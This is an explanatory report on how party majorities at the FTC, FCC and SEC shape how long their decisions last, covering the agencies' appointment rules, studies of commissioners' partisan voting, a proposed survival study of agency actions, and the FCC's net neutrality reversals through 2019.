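# Party Majorities at the FTC, FCC and SEC and How Long Their AI Enforcement Lasts

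## How a commission votes and how its decisions are undone

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are US federal agencies whose members decide by vote. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices and enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department. The FCC regulates broadcasting, telephone and other communications networks. The SEC oversees the stock markets and the firms that sell investments or advise on them. Together they have made most federal enforcement policy on artificial intelligence, mainly by applying laws that Congress wrote before the technology existed. Their members change with elections, and a decision may not last once the majority that adopted it is gone.

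### Five seats

Each commission has five seats. The President nominates the members, the Senate confirms them by majority vote, and no more than three may belong to one party, a limit called the party cap. Terms end in different years so that no President can fill all five seats at once. Most of the other details are in three sections of the U.S. Code: *Federal Trade Commission established; membership; vacancies; seal*, *Federal Communications Commission* and *Securities and Exchange Commission*. The FTC and the SEC wrote their own quorum rules.

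| | FTC | FCC | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | 7 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Staying on after the term ends | Until a successor takes office, without limit | Until a successor takes office, but not past the end of the next session of Congress | Same as the FCC |
| Quorum | A majority of the members in office and not recused | Three | Three, or however many remain in office |
| Further rule on party | None | None | Appointments alternate between parties "as nearly as may be practicable" |
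| Grounds for dismissal in the statute | "Inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" | None | None |

The FTC's list of grounds gave commissioners for-cause removal protection, meaning a President could dismiss them only for stated faults. That protection ended in June 2026, when the Supreme Court allowed President Trump to remove FTC members, according to MediaPost's *SCOTUS Allows Trump To Oust FTC Members* (2026).

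The party cap limits how many seats one party can hold, but no statute obliges a President to fill the seats that the other party would normally hold. At the SEC, the last two Democrats left in January 2025 and January 2026, and Trump replaced neither, according to Chief Investment Officer's *SEC Dwindles to 2 Commissioners This Week*. When the Republican Hester Peirce left in October 2026, two Republicans remained. The SEC's alternation clause gave Democrats an argument that they lacked elsewhere. In June 2026, all eleven Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee wrote in a letter that naming a Republican to Peirce's seat without also naming a Democrat would break the law (quoted in Ervine 2026, *Senate Democrats Want the White House to Fill SEC Vacancies*). In November, Trump nominated one Republican and one Democrat (Almazora 2026, *Trump nominates Johnson, Levine to fill SEC’s empty commission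 seats*).

The FCC has no such clause, and the White House moved to fill its third Republican seat while leaving a Democratic one empty, according to Law360's *Trump Pick Sets Stage For More Fights Over FCC's Power*. Senators have traditionally responded to such moves by pairing nominees, which means holding back votes for one party's nominee until the other party's also comes to the floor. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Calls for Bipartisan FCC Nominations* (2026) collects a year and a half of demands for pairing. This custom works only when the minority can block or delay a vote. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so the administration is hurrying to confirm nominees before then, including one for the FTC, as Godoy (2026) described in *Trump’s latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*.

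Vacancies can also prevent a commission from acting. The FCC needs three members by statute, and with two seats empty it now has exactly three. The SEC's governing act sets no quorum, and the agency's own 1995 rule already allowed two members, or one, to act if nobody else was in office. The SEC's *Commission Quorum Requirement*, released on September 30, 2026, also lets one commissioner decide a matter alone when every colleague in office is disqualified from it. The SEC adopted the change without asking for public comment, on the ground that it concerned only internal organization.

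A chair has more power than a single vote. The President picks the chair from among the members and can usually pick another at will. At the FTC, a 1950 reorganization plan gave the chair control of staff appointments, the distribution of work and spending, though the full commission still approves the heads of major units. *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* (Datla and Revesz, 2013) surveyed the law and research on such agencies and concluded that chairs generally control the agenda. A majority without the chair can vote proposals down but struggles to bring its own forward. The other members do have a check under a 1961 plan, which lets the FTC delegate decisions to staff but allows a majority "less one member" to call any of them up for review. On a full commission that means two votes, the number of seats the party cap leaves for the minority, so the minority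 loses this check if both seats are empty.

### Why a new President soon has a majority

In principle, staggered terms should limit how quickly a President can replace commissioners. One FCC term ends each year, so a President who waited for terms to run out would need three years to appoint three members. It could take longer at the FTC, where seven-year terms for five seats leave two years in every cycle when no term ends. An FTC chart (2018) shows that the first five terms ended in 1917 through 1921 and the next five in 1924 through 1928. On that pattern, the next two years without an expiring term are 2027 and 2028.

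In practice, a new President's party gains a majority much faster, partly because of the party cap. Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance with Bite*, point out that the cap means a new President faces at worst a 3–2 opposing majority. If the President's party already holds the other two seats, one departure from the opposing side creates a tie, and filling that seat gives the President's party a majority.

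Datla and Revesz cite a study of 1945 to 1970 in which commissioners left twice as fast in the twelve months after a new President took office as they did later. SEC chairs typically leave the commission altogether when the White House changes hands. But Datla and Revesz also cite Neal Devins and David Lewis, who found that commissioners of the opposing party now serve out most or all of their terms. These findings are compatible because ordinary members may stay when the chair leaves, and if the majority is a single seat, the chair's departure is often enough to end it.

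The SEC's majority changed parties in January 2025 without a Senate vote. The commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. Jaime Lizárraga, a Democrat, left that month, and the Democratic chair, Gary Gensler, stepped down on the day Trump took office. That left two Republicans and one Democrat.

President Biden, however, had no majority at the FCC from January 2021 to September 2023. The commission had two Democrats and two Republicans because the Senate never confirmed his first nominee for the fifth seat. A majority also matters more than it once did. Feinstein and Hemel estimated the ideology of 578 appointees to 23 agencies from their campaign donations and found that, since the mid-1990s, members from the party opposed to the President have tended to be real partisans. Earlier Presidents often chose moderates from the opposing party. Members are therefore more likely now to vote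 along party lines on contested matters.

### Seven forms of decision

What a new majority can undo, and how quickly, depends on the form its predecessors chose.

Closing an investigation has no binding effect. The company gets no clearance, the FTC normally states in its closing letters that it may act later, and a new chair can have staff reopen the file within days. The main obstacles are stale evidence and time limits (five years for most federal civil penalties). But if the agency agrees to dismiss a lawsuit "with prejudice", no later majority can sue the same defendant over the same claims.

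A consent order is a settlement that binds the company that signed it, without a court ruling on whether the company broke the law. At the FTC, the commissioners vote to accept the terms, take public comments for 30 days and then make the order final. The order normally lasts 20 years, and each violation exposes the company to civil penalties. Because the commission issued the order, a later majority can reopen and cancel it without going to a judge, as the FTC did in 2025 with its order against Rytr, an AI writing service. Some settlements, particularly those involving money, are court orders, and a judge has to agree to any change.

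In a policy statement, a commission announces how it interprets the law. The statement does not bind companies or require public comment, and a simple majority can withdraw it whenever the chair schedules a vote. In 2015 the FTC adopted a statement on unfair methods of competition by 4–1, with one Republican voting in favor. In July 2021, about two weeks after Lina Khan became chair, the FTC withdrew it by 3–2. Democrats held the majority both times, so neither the statement's bipartisan support nor the same party's return to power protected it.

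A commission can issue a declaratory ruling, which falls somewhere between a statement and a regulation, to resolve a dispute or uncertainty about how an existing law applies, such as whether an old statute covers a new technology. The FCC uses these rulings often, usually after inviting comments, which takes months. It can replace one with another by majority vote if it explains the change. Companies that FCC law covers have generally treated the rulings as binding, but in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) the Supreme Court held that trial judges hearing private lawsuits need not accept the FCC's reading of the statute. Declaratory rulings are therefore weaker than they were, even while the majority that adopted them remains in office.

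A rule binds a whole industry, and the Administrative Procedure Act requires a commission to follow the same steps to repeal one as to issue it. The commission must publish a proposal, take comments, answer the important ones and give reasons, which usually takes more than a year. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), a new majority must acknowledge that it is changing policy and give good reasons, but it does not have to prove that the new policy is better. It must give fuller reasons if the change contradicts the agency's earlier findings of fact or if people have relied on the old policy. For most FTC rules on unfair or deceptive practices, Congress added further steps, including a chance for an informal hearing. A mistake at any step can be grounds for a lawsuit. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule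 on subscriptions, days before its main provisions were to take effect, because the agency had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives.

Congress can undo a rule faster under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. An agency must send each new rule to Congress, and members then have about 60 working days to introduce a resolution of disapproval. Opponents cannot filibuster the resolution in the Senate, so 51 votes are enough, or 50 plus the Vice President's. If both chambers pass it and the President signs it, the rule is void, and the agency may not reissue it in "substantially the same" form unless a new law authorizes it. If a rule arrives in about the last 60 working days of a session, the review period restarts in the next session. A new Congress and President can therefore void a rule from the final months of the previous presidency. Congress used this process to void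 the FCC's privacy rule for internet providers, which commissioners adopted 3–2 in October 2016, and Trump signed the resolution in April 2017.

The scope of the ban on reissue is still unsettled. The 2016 package included duties to report data breaches, and in 2025 a divided federal appeals court let the FCC keep a later breach rule, reasoning that the ban applied to the package as a whole. The act also covers many policy statements but exempts rules on internal procedure, and the SEC relied on that exemption for its quorum change. The act is of little use in a divided government, because a President would ordinarily veto a resolution against the work of his own appointees, and an override takes two thirds of each chamber. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027.

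A commission cannot overturn a court ruling by vote. A judgment binds the parties, and the reasoning of an appeals court binds the trial courts beneath it. Only the same court, a higher court or a change in the law can displace a ruling. A new majority can still drop an appeal or settle before judgment. The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended the practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes, also left commissions less room to adopt a different reading of a statute after a court has ruled.

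A statute binds everyone it covers, including the commissions. Unless the courts find it unconstitutional, undoing it requires a repeal approved by both chambers and the President, which in practice takes 60 votes in the Senate. The 60-vote threshold also makes statutes hard to pass. A bill to divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission failed a procedural vote 49–50 on September 15, 2026, Almazora reported, and both agencies have since been writing crypto policy under their existing powers.

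A decision's durability is how long it keeps its legal force, and how long the commission enforces it, after the majority that adopted it is gone. A commission can leave a rule in force but bring no cases under it, or stop defending it in court. Even a statute can go unenforced if only the commission may sue under it.

### Section 5 and the weight of a settlement

Most FTC action on AI rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the business did not intend to deceive them. A practice is unfair, with or without deception, if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

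The FTC's unfairness and deception tests both began as policy statements, and both have lasted. Congress wrote the unfairness test into the statute in 1994, so no commission majority can loosen it. The deception test comes from a 1983 statement that passed by only 3–2, but the FTC began applying it in its own cases the next year, courts adopted it, and it has remained in use under every majority since.

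Few companies fight the FTC to a judgment, so consent orders make up most of its enforcement record. They do not set precedent as a court ruling does, because no judge has decided the disputed question. The Supreme Court remarked in 1961 that negotiated settlements cannot be persuasively cited in litigation. Under the FTC Act, if the agency wins a contested case and issues a final order against a practice, it can seek civil penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing. A consent order does not give it that power.

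Lawyers still study the FTC's settlements. The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in 2014 that its privacy settlements had come to work much like judge-made law, because companies read each new one for clues to what the agency would attack next. "Enforcement precedent" in this looser sense is a pattern of past cases from which companies predict future ones. Agencies have reasons to make policy this way. Datla and Revesz quote a former member of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission who thought it safer than making rules, because it is incremental and "you present a moving target". But the prediction holds only while companies expect the next majority to bring similar cases, and a new chair can end that expectation without reopening any past orders.

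### What "partisan composition" can mean

A decision can depend on a commission's partisan composition in three senses: the split in the vote at adoption, the majority in office when someone later tries to undo the decision, or the party of the President, who chooses the chair and the nominees. These often differ. From February 2017 to the spring of 2018, under a Republican President, the FTC had one Republican and one Democrat, so no contested action could pass unless both agreed, and many votes were 2–0. A 2–0 vote at the SEC in November 2026 has the same tally but needs only two Republicans.

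## What studies of commissioners' votes have found

Researchers have measured commissioners' loyalty to their parties since at least the 1960s. Most of the evidence on votes comes from the FCC, because its members disagree on the record far more often than members of other commissions. In a 2007 working paper, the legal scholar Daniel Ho counted 172 dissents and concurrences per FCC commissioner, against 12 at the FTC and 6 at the SEC. (A commissioner who concurs accepts the result but not all of the reasoning.) Feinstein and Hemel, who cite these figures, point out that Ho's method needs many divided votes and so cannot work at most other agencies. They also cite scholars who consider the FCC unusually political, so the FTC and SEC may not behave the same way.

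### Real opponents or tame ones

The party cap is a weak check if a President can fill the other party's seats with people who agree with him. A 1976 Senate report concluded that Presidents of both parties had done this. Nixon appointed James Quello to the FCC as a Democrat, though Quello had given $1,100 to Nixon's 1972 reelection campaign.

In 1964, Stuart Nagel and Martin Lubin studied decisions from 1936, 1946 and 1956 at seven agencies, including the FTC, FCC and SEC. They called a decision liberal if it favored consumers, investors, labor, small firms or more competition, and compared each commissioner's liberal score with the agency's average. According to Feinstein and Hemel, 64% of Democrats appointed by Republican Presidents scored above that average, as did 54% of Democrats appointed by Democratic Presidents. Among Republicans, 46% of those appointed by Democratic Presidents and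 33% of those appointed by Republican Presidents scored above it.

By these numbers, a member's own party mattered more than the President's. But the method depends on someone's judgment of which outcome is liberal, and the cases change with the commission, since a labor union will bring bolder claims to a board it expects to be friendly. The average also depends on who sits on the commission. Of the three years, only 1956 had a Republican President, so many of the Democrats in the 64% group probably sat on commissions with Republican majorities, where it was easier to be more liberal than average.

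Ho avoided the labeling problem by using a model that placed FCC commissioners along a single line according to who voted with whom, without first judging which side was liberal. Party strongly predicted votes, even after he accounted for the appointing President. In his estimates, the most conservative member was a Republican appointed by Clinton, and the three most liberal were Democrats appointed by Reagan and the two Bushes.

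### How long a takeover takes

If commissioners vote with their parties, a new President needs a majority from his own party, whoever appointed its members. In *Not-So-Independent Agencies*, Devins and Lewis (2008) measured how long Presidents take to get that majority, using the appointment records of twelve commissions from Warren Harding's presidency to George W. Bush's. They expected to find that quick turnover let Presidents gain control early.

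Research has found that Presidents needed nine or ten months on average to gain a party majority on a commission, and 26 months to have appointed a majority of its members. Presidents who succeeded someone from their own party had a majority within one or two months, while those who replaced a President of the other party needed 13 or 14. The average wait grew to 20 months for Clinton and George W. Bush, as Senate confirmation slowed and members of the opposing party stayed on longer. After a change of party in the White House, members of the opposing party left about four and a half months before their terms ended, while members of the new President's party left eleven months before.

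Devins and Lewis concluded that polarization delays a President's majority but makes it more dependable once it arrives, because its members already agree with him. If so, a predecessor's decisions would be fairly safe for about a year and vulnerable after that. The wait varies widely around the average, however. Trump had a majority at the SEC on his first day in January 2025, while Biden waited 32 months for one at the FCC. Devins and Lewis's data are appointment dates, so for the claim that new majorities act together, they relied on Ho's work and on evidence about Congress.

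### Why the FCC studies disagree

Two years later, another study of the FCC, *Partisans & Partisan Commissions* (2010), seemed to contradict Ho. Brown and Candeub collected more than 8,000 final FCC orders from 1977 to 2003. They excluded proposals and reports, which do not settle anyone's legal rights, and orders that staff issued without a commission vote. They also excluded the chair's votes, since chairs almost always support the items they put on the agenda. That left 32,515 votes by other members, most of them on unanimous decisions.

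They then estimated how likely a member was to support an order that the chair supported. The table gives their estimates for all members and for four individuals. The estimates exclude disputes over the regional Bell companies, the local telephone monopolies created by the breakup of AT&T.

| Commissioner | Chair from own party | Chair from other party | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 95.8% | 92.1% | 3.7 |
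| Ervin Duggan (Democrat) | 97.6% | 97.0% | 0.6 |
| Andrew Barrett (Republican) | 97.5% | 96.8% | 0.7 |
| Harold Furchtgott-Roth (Republican) | 88.4% | 82.7% | 5.7 |
| Benjamin Hooks (Democrat) | 79.0% | 73.2% | 5.8 |

Under a chair from the other party, Duggan and Hooks differed by almost 24 points, about six times the average gap between the parties. Brown and Candeub concluded that personality, career plans or a patron in Congress often mattered more than party. Measuring the difference between Duggan and Hooks against the party gap is somewhat unfair, because it compares the two extremes of a group of four with an average for everyone. Hooks also left the FCC in July 1977, so the data can include only a few months of his votes. Without him, the largest difference falls to about 14 points, still nearly four times the party gap.

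The study's figures for dissents show more partisanship than its conclusion suggests. Under Michael Powell, a Republican who chaired the FCC from 2001 to 2005, a Democrat had a 3.3% chance of dissenting from an order that Powell supported, and a Republican had a 1.3% chance. Under the Democrat Reed Hundt in the 1990s, the chances were 0.5% for Republicans and 0.2% for Democrats. Dissent was rare in both periods, but members of the other party were about two and a half times as likely to dissent as members of the chair's party.

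Brown and Candeub attributed the unanimity to the chair's control of the agenda. A chair can hold back orders that would lose or cause a fight, so a record of agreement partly reflects the chair's choices. They also found that in disputes over the Bell companies, the party gap in support for the chair was 4.0 points before 1997 and 7.3 after. A contentious telecommunications law had passed in 1996, but they also suspected a change in the nomination process. From about 1997, each party's Senate leaders chose the candidates for their party's seats and the Senate confirmed them in packages, which may have brought in stronger partisans.

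A later count suggests that the trend continued. In the Technology Policy Institute's *The Partisan FCC*, the economist Scott Wallsten calculated the share of orders that passed with every Democrat on one side and every Republican on the other. That share was 26% under Tom Wheeler, the Democratic chair at the time, compared with averages of 8% under earlier Democratic chairs since Hundt and 4% under Republican chairs. Under Wheeler, 47% of orders were unanimous, compared with about 65% under earlier Democrats and 58% under Republicans.

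The studies conflict partly because they count different orders. Brown and Candeub counted roughly 300 a year, many of them uncontroversial, so a 3–2 vote on net neutrality, the policy of barring internet providers from blocking or slowing traffic, counts no more than an order about a single company's license. Wallsten's figures for earlier chairs cover only major orders, taken from lists the chairs made as they left. Wheeler had no such list, so Wallsten used every order. Wheeler's record still looked far more divided than the others, even though including routine orders should have had the opposite effect. But former chairs may have left their most divisive orders off the lists, in which case their figures of 8% and 4% are too low. The routine orders that Wallsten mentions all come from public meetings. If he counted only orders from those meetings, he missed the ones that commissioners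 approve in writing between meetings, and Wheeler's 26% is too high for the commission's work as a whole.

The studies also use different units. When an order passes 3–2 on party lines, Wallsten records one party-line order, while Brown and Candeub record four votes besides the chair's, two of them dissents. Wheeler's 26% party-line rate would therefore appear in their data as a dissent rate of about 13%. Ho used only divided votes and asked which members took the same side, while Brown and Candeub asked how often anyone broke with the chair. Commissioners can therefore dissent rarely and still divide by party when they do.

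Both sides are partly right about the chair. Party-line votes were rarer under the Republican chairs of 2001 to 2009 than under the earlier Democrats, so partisanship did not rise steadily and depended partly on who ran the agency. The large number of routine orders is irrelevant to the question of which decisions last, though, since a new majority has little reason to revisit them.

### Partisan sorting

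The best explanation for the rise in partisanship is sorting, in which conservatives gathered in the Republican Party and liberals in the Democratic Party. In the early 1960s the Democrats still had a conservative southern wing, and the Republicans had northern liberals, so a President who had to give a seat to the other party could find a member of it who shared his views. As southern conservatives became Republicans and liberal Republicans disappeared, Presidents had fewer such people to choose from.

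Feinstein and Hemel tested the sorting explanation against the possibility that the Senate forces Presidents to choose real opponents. They had donation scores for 578 of the 722 people appointed between 1979 and 2014, on a scale from −2 for the most liberal donors to 2 for the most conservative. If Senate pressure were the cause, Presidents and their cross-party appointees should have been furthest apart when the other party controlled the Senate. Feinstein and Hemel found no such pattern. The distance grew over time, as expected if sorting were the cause. The Republicans Clinton and Obama appointed tended to be quite conservative, unlike the moderates Carter had often chosen.

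This does not rule out Senate pressure. Until November 2013, 41 senators could block a nominee, so the minority party usually had some power, and comparing divided with unified government would miss much of that power's effect. Ho's figures also show that the Senate increasingly confirmed the two parties' nominees together. Before 1980, 24% of nominees were confirmed within two days of another nominee, and afterward 48% were. Sorting and bargaining probably reinforced each other.

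Presidents could also have gotten around the cap by giving the other party's seats to friendly independents, but they seldom did. Feinstein and Hemel found only seven independents among 216 cross-party appointments, and most of them had ties to the other party. They warned in 2018 that a President could tilt a commission by filling his own party's seats quickly and delaying the rest, as the White House has since tried to do at the FCC.

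### The SEC's language and the chair's power

Donations show what commissioners believed but not how they acted in office. In "The Partisanship of Financial Regulators", Joseph Engelberg, Matthew Henriksson, Asaf Manela and Jared Williams studied partisanship at the SEC and the Federal Reserve. According to Miller's *Study* (2023), a summary from Washington University in St. Louis, they identified phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic members of Congress, such as "red tape" and "climate change", and looked for them in regulators' language from 1920 to 2019. Federal Reserve governors stayed relatively nonpartisan throughout, while partisanship at the SEC rose to a record high. The language of new rules tended to resemble that of the party that held the majority. Between 2006 and 2019, dissents at the SEC also became much more common, and most followed party lines.

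They attribute the increase to more partisan commissioners replacing less partisan ones. That fits the sorting explanation and means the SEC's positions depend heavily on who holds the seats. The contrast with the Federal Reserve is harder to interpret. Its governors have 14-year terms and no party cap, and its main work is monetary policy, so any of these differences could account for the result.

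*Disappearing Commissioners* (Feinstein and Zaring, 2024) recorded the service of 684 members of eleven commissions, from each agency's founding to early 2022. Members other than the chair who joined in the 1980s stayed 6.0 years on average, compared with 5.1 years for those who joined in the 1990s, 4.8 in the 2000s and 3.9 in the 2010s. Chairs' tenures did not decline steadily. The trend is weak for individuals, since the year in which someone joined explains only about 2% of the variation in how long members stayed.

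This seems to contradict Devins and Lewis, who found that opposition members were serving out more of their terms. Both findings can be true if slow confirmations mean that members start partway through a term and fewer win a second one. They would then leave near the end of the term after only a few years in office.

Feinstein and Zaring suspect that members leave because the job has become less rewarding as chairs have gained power. The chair's staff draft complex rules, and at the SEC the head of enforcement reports to the chair alone. Commissions also hand decisions to staff. Between 1980 and 2016, independent commissions announced 600 such transfers, 365 of them to career civil servants. Michael O'Rielly, a Republican on the FCC, complained in 2015 that losing a 3–2 vote was bad enough, but that watching a staff bureau build on the decision for years was worse. Studies of votes miss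 these staff decisions, along with the cases a chair never opens.

### From votes to durability

These studies support the fairly firm conclusion that a new majority will usually disagree with the old one on contested questions. They do not track whether the new majority goes on to cancel the old one's decisions. We cannot infer that from disagreement alone, because a majority may dislike a rule but lack the time, legal grounds or interest to repeal it.

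The closest this research comes to measuring how long a commission's decisions last is a 2020 survey of federal executives, reported in Devins and Lewis's *The Independent Agency Myth* (2023). The executives rated how much their agency's agenda had changed after Trump replaced Obama, on a scale from 0 to 3. Executive agencies averaged 1.95, large independent agencies 1.67 and small ones 1.23. The difference between executive and large independent agencies was not statistically significant. The FCC ranked in the top third of all agencies, above the Defense Department, and Devins and Lewis attributed such differences to whether an agency handles issues that divide the parties. The survey covers only one change of President and measures only changes in agenda, and a commission can change its priorities completely while leaving its predecessors' orders in force.

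A direct test would start with a list of agency actions rather than commissioners. For each action, a researcher would record the vote, the action's legal form, the statute it relied on, and when and how it ended. Three FTC and FCC decisions from the previous section show what the entries would look like.

| Action | Vote | Legal form | Statutory basis | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC statement on deception, 1983 | 3–2 | Policy statement | Ban on deceptive practices in Section 5 | Still in use |
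| FTC statement on unfair methods of competition, 2015 | 4–1 | Policy statement | Ban on unfair methods of competition in the FTC Act | FTC withdrew it, July 2021 |
| FCC privacy rule for internet providers, 2016 | 3–2 | Rule | Customer privacy duties in the Communications Act | Congress voided it, April 2017 |

The vote margin is a poor guide to how long these decisions last, since one of the 3–2 decisions has lasted more than forty years and the 4–1 decision is no longer in effect. Three cases are too few to prove anything, and a real test would need hundreds. It should include only actions with continuing effect, such as rules, statements and orders that restrict future conduct, because there is little use in reversing a fine that a company has already paid.

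The clock should start when a majority of the other party takes office. Before that day the people who adopted the action can protect it, and its survival says little. The researcher then calculates a hazard, which is the risk that an action ends in a given year if it has lasted until then:

**hazard in year t = reversals during year t ÷ actions still in force at the start of year t**

Suppose 100 actions are in force when the majority changes, and the new majority cancels 10 in the first year. The hazard for that year is 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. If it cancels 9 of the remaining 90 in the second year, the hazard is again 10%, and 81 actions survive. An action still in force when the study ends counts in every year up to that point, so the calculation doesn't require guessing how long it will last.

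To compare the possible causes, the researcher can treat each as a multiplier:

**hazard for one action = baseline hazard × vote multiplier × form multiplier × statute multiplier**

The baseline is the yearly risk for a reference case, say a unanimous consent order under a statute that clearly covers the conduct. A multiplier of 1 means a feature makes no difference to that risk, and 2 means it doubles it. If the multiplier for party-line votes stayed well above 1 after the researcher accounted for form and statute, the split at adoption would help predict survival. If it fell to about 1, form and statute would explain the apparent effect of the split.

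Party-line decisions could seem more fragile than unanimous ones even if the vote had no effect. Suppose that new majorities cancel 40% of policy statements and 10% of consent orders in their first year, whatever the original vote. Suppose also that 40 actions passed on party lines (30 statements and 10 consent orders) and 60 passed unanimously (10 statements and 50 consent orders). The new majority would cancel 13 of the 40 party-line actions, or about a third, but only 9 of the 60 unanimous ones, or 15%, because more of the party-line actions were policy statements.

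### What could mislead the test

The most serious confounder is a novel legal theory, which makes both a split vote and a reversal in court more likely. When a commission applies an old statute to something new, the minority often objects that Congress never gave it that power. Companies that dislike the decision then make the same objection in court, and judges have become more receptive to it. Feinstein and Zaring describe how the Supreme Court now demands clear authorization from Congress in some cases of great economic or political importance. A researcher who looked only at votes would attribute the reversal to the split vote instead of the legal theory.

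To address this, researchers could measure novelty separately by having people who do not know the vote or the outcome rate each action on whether the agency had used the same theory before and whether a court had accepted it. Even then, the vote itself may cause some of the effect, because a dissent can give the company's lawyers their argument and give a future majority an explanation for changing course. Novelty ratings would not separate the dissent's influence from the weakness of the theory.

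Court defeats also need to be recorded separately from repeals by a new majority, because they can come while the original majority is still in office. In 2010 the SEC voted 3–2 to help large shareholders put their own candidates for director on company ballots. The three members who had voted for the rule were still in office in 2011 when a federal appeals court struck it down, faulting the agency's analysis of costs and benefits. Counting this case as a repeal by a new majority would exaggerate the effect of elections.

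The importance of a decision creates a similar problem, because major decisions attract both dissents and the next chair's attention, while minor ones are rarely repealed. The expected loss of a majority can also affect a decision's legal form. A chair who expects to lose the majority may choose a form that is hard to undo, which would make that form look weaker than it is because chairs had used it for the decisions most at risk. Or the chair may rush out a policy statement because there is no time for a rule, in which case the haste, rather than the form, might be the cause of a later reversal.

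The vote count can mislead when seats are empty, since a 2–0 vote may or may not include the other party. The researcher should record whether anyone from the other party voted in favor and set aside cases in which it had no member. The researcher should also keep tracking a policy after the original party returns to power, because the FTC's 2015 statement lasted through a Republican majority before a Democratic one rescinded it.

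Some decisions gradually lose their effect with no clear end date, because a majority can stop enforcing a rule without holding a vote. A second measure, the time since the commission last enforced the decision, would catch some of these cases. It would also produce false alarms, because the commission has nothing to enforce when everyone obeys a rule.

The main limit on such a study is the small number of changes in party control. Since 2000 the White House has changed parties in 2001, 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025, which gives at most fifteen changes of majority across the three commissions. The list may include hundreds of actions, but those that face the same new majority are not independent evidence, because they also face the same chair, priorities and courts. A study of this size could detect large differences, such as those between policy statements and rules, but would probably miss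 small ones. Almost all of its results would also come from years when the FTC's members still had legal protection against dismissal.

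## The FCC from 2005 to 2025: net neutrality and AI-generated voices

In the fight over net neutrality, the FCC reversed itself three times between 2002 and 2024 on how the law classifies internet access. Congress did not change the disputed definitions during that time, so the case comes close to separating the effect of a commission's votes from the effect of the law.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 defines two categories of service. A "telecommunications service" carries information of the customer's choosing, between points the customer chooses, without changing it. An "information service" lets customers acquire, store, retrieve or otherwise handle information by means of telecommunications. Telecommunications providers are common carriers under Title II of the Communications Act, so they must serve everyone on fair and equal terms, as telephone companies do. Information services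 fall under Title I, which gives the FCC little direct power. Net neutrality is in substance a duty to treat traffic equally, so the FCC's authority to impose it came to depend on which category internet access fell into.

The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, heard every challenge except the last, which went to the Sixth Circuit in Cincinnati.

| Year | FCC action | Vote | Claimed authority | Result in court |
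|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Policy statement | 4–0, two members from each party | Title I | No direct challenge |
| 2008 | Order against Comcast | 3–2, Republican chair with two Democrats | Title I | Set aside, 2010 |
| 2010 | First binding rules | 3–2, Democrats in favor | Section 706 of the 1996 act, Title I | Mostly set aside, 2014 |
| 2015 | Reclassification and stricter rules | 3–2, Democrats in favor | Title II | Upheld, 2016 |
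| 2017 | Repeal | 3–2, Republicans in favor | Title I | Mostly upheld, 2019 |
| 2024 | Restoration | 3–2, Democrats in favor | Title II | Set aside, January 2025 |

### A unanimous statement with no force

In August 2005 the FCC released telephone companies' broadband from common-carrier duties, as it had already done for cable. On the same day it adopted a policy statement, printed in its *Appropriate Framework for Broadband Access to the Internet over Wireline Facilities* (2005). The FCC declared that consumers were entitled to reach the lawful content of their choice, run the applications they wanted, connect any legal device that did not harm the network, and choose among competing providers. It noted in a footnote that it was not adopting rules. All four members in office approved the statement, and the FCC's *Disclosure Requirements for the Open Internet* later described it as bipartisan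 and unanimous. The agency also made the principles temporarily binding on a few companies as conditions for approving their mergers.

The statement's first real test came after the Associated Press found in 2007 that Comcast was interfering with BitTorrent, a file-sharing program. Kevin Martin, the Republican chair, could not persuade the other two Republicans to act, so in 2008 he joined the two Democrats in ordering Comcast to stop. Robert McDowell, one of the dissenting Republicans, objected that the commission had no rule to enforce. The order had support from both parties, as the statement had in 2005, but the D.C. Circuit set it aside in *Comcast v. FCC* (2010). The FCC had relied on its "ancillary" authority, a general power to do what its specific duties require. The judges held that Congress's broad declarations about the internet were not enough and that the FCC had not tied the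 order to any specific duty.

Julius Genachowski, the next Democratic chair, wrote binding rules. According to Roll Call's *Timeline of the FCC and Broadband* (2014), the commission adopted them on December 21, 2010. The rules required providers to disclose how they managed their networks and barred them from blocking lawful traffic. Home internet providers also could not discriminate unreasonably among kinds of traffic. Genachowski left broadband in the information category and relied mainly on section 706, which tells the FCC to encourage the spread of broadband.

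In *Verizon v. FCC* (2014), the D.C. Circuit accepted section 706 as a source of authority but held that the FCC could not impose common-carrier duties on companies it had itself classified as something other than common carriers. The court struck down the bans on blocking and discrimination but left the disclosure rule in place. All of these rules had passed in a single order by a 3–2 vote, so the vote cannot explain why only the disclosure rule survived.

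### Title II, repeal and restoration

The *Verizon* ruling left Title II as the only secure basis for strong rules. Tom Wheeler, who became chair in 2013, first proposed weaker rules, then changed course after the FCC received nearly four million comments and President Obama publicly urged stronger ones. In February 2015 the FCC reclassified broadband, including mobile service, under Title II and barred providers from blocking traffic, slowing it or selling priority. To address fears of utility-style regulation, the majority declined to use most of its Title II powers. In the published order, the FCC (2015) renounced industry-wide rate regulation and called its approach "light-touch". The D.C. Circuit upheld the order 2–1 in 2016.

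Ajit Pai had dissented in 2015, and Trump made him chair in January 2017. That December the new majority again classified broadband as an information service and repealed the bans. It kept a version of the disclosure rule and declared that states could not adopt their own net neutrality rules. The Senate voted 52–47 in May 2018 to void the repeal under the Congressional Review Act, but the House never voted on the resolution. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) the D.C. Circuit upheld the new classification but struck down the ban on state rules. It also sent three issues back for more explanation, including the effect on public safety.

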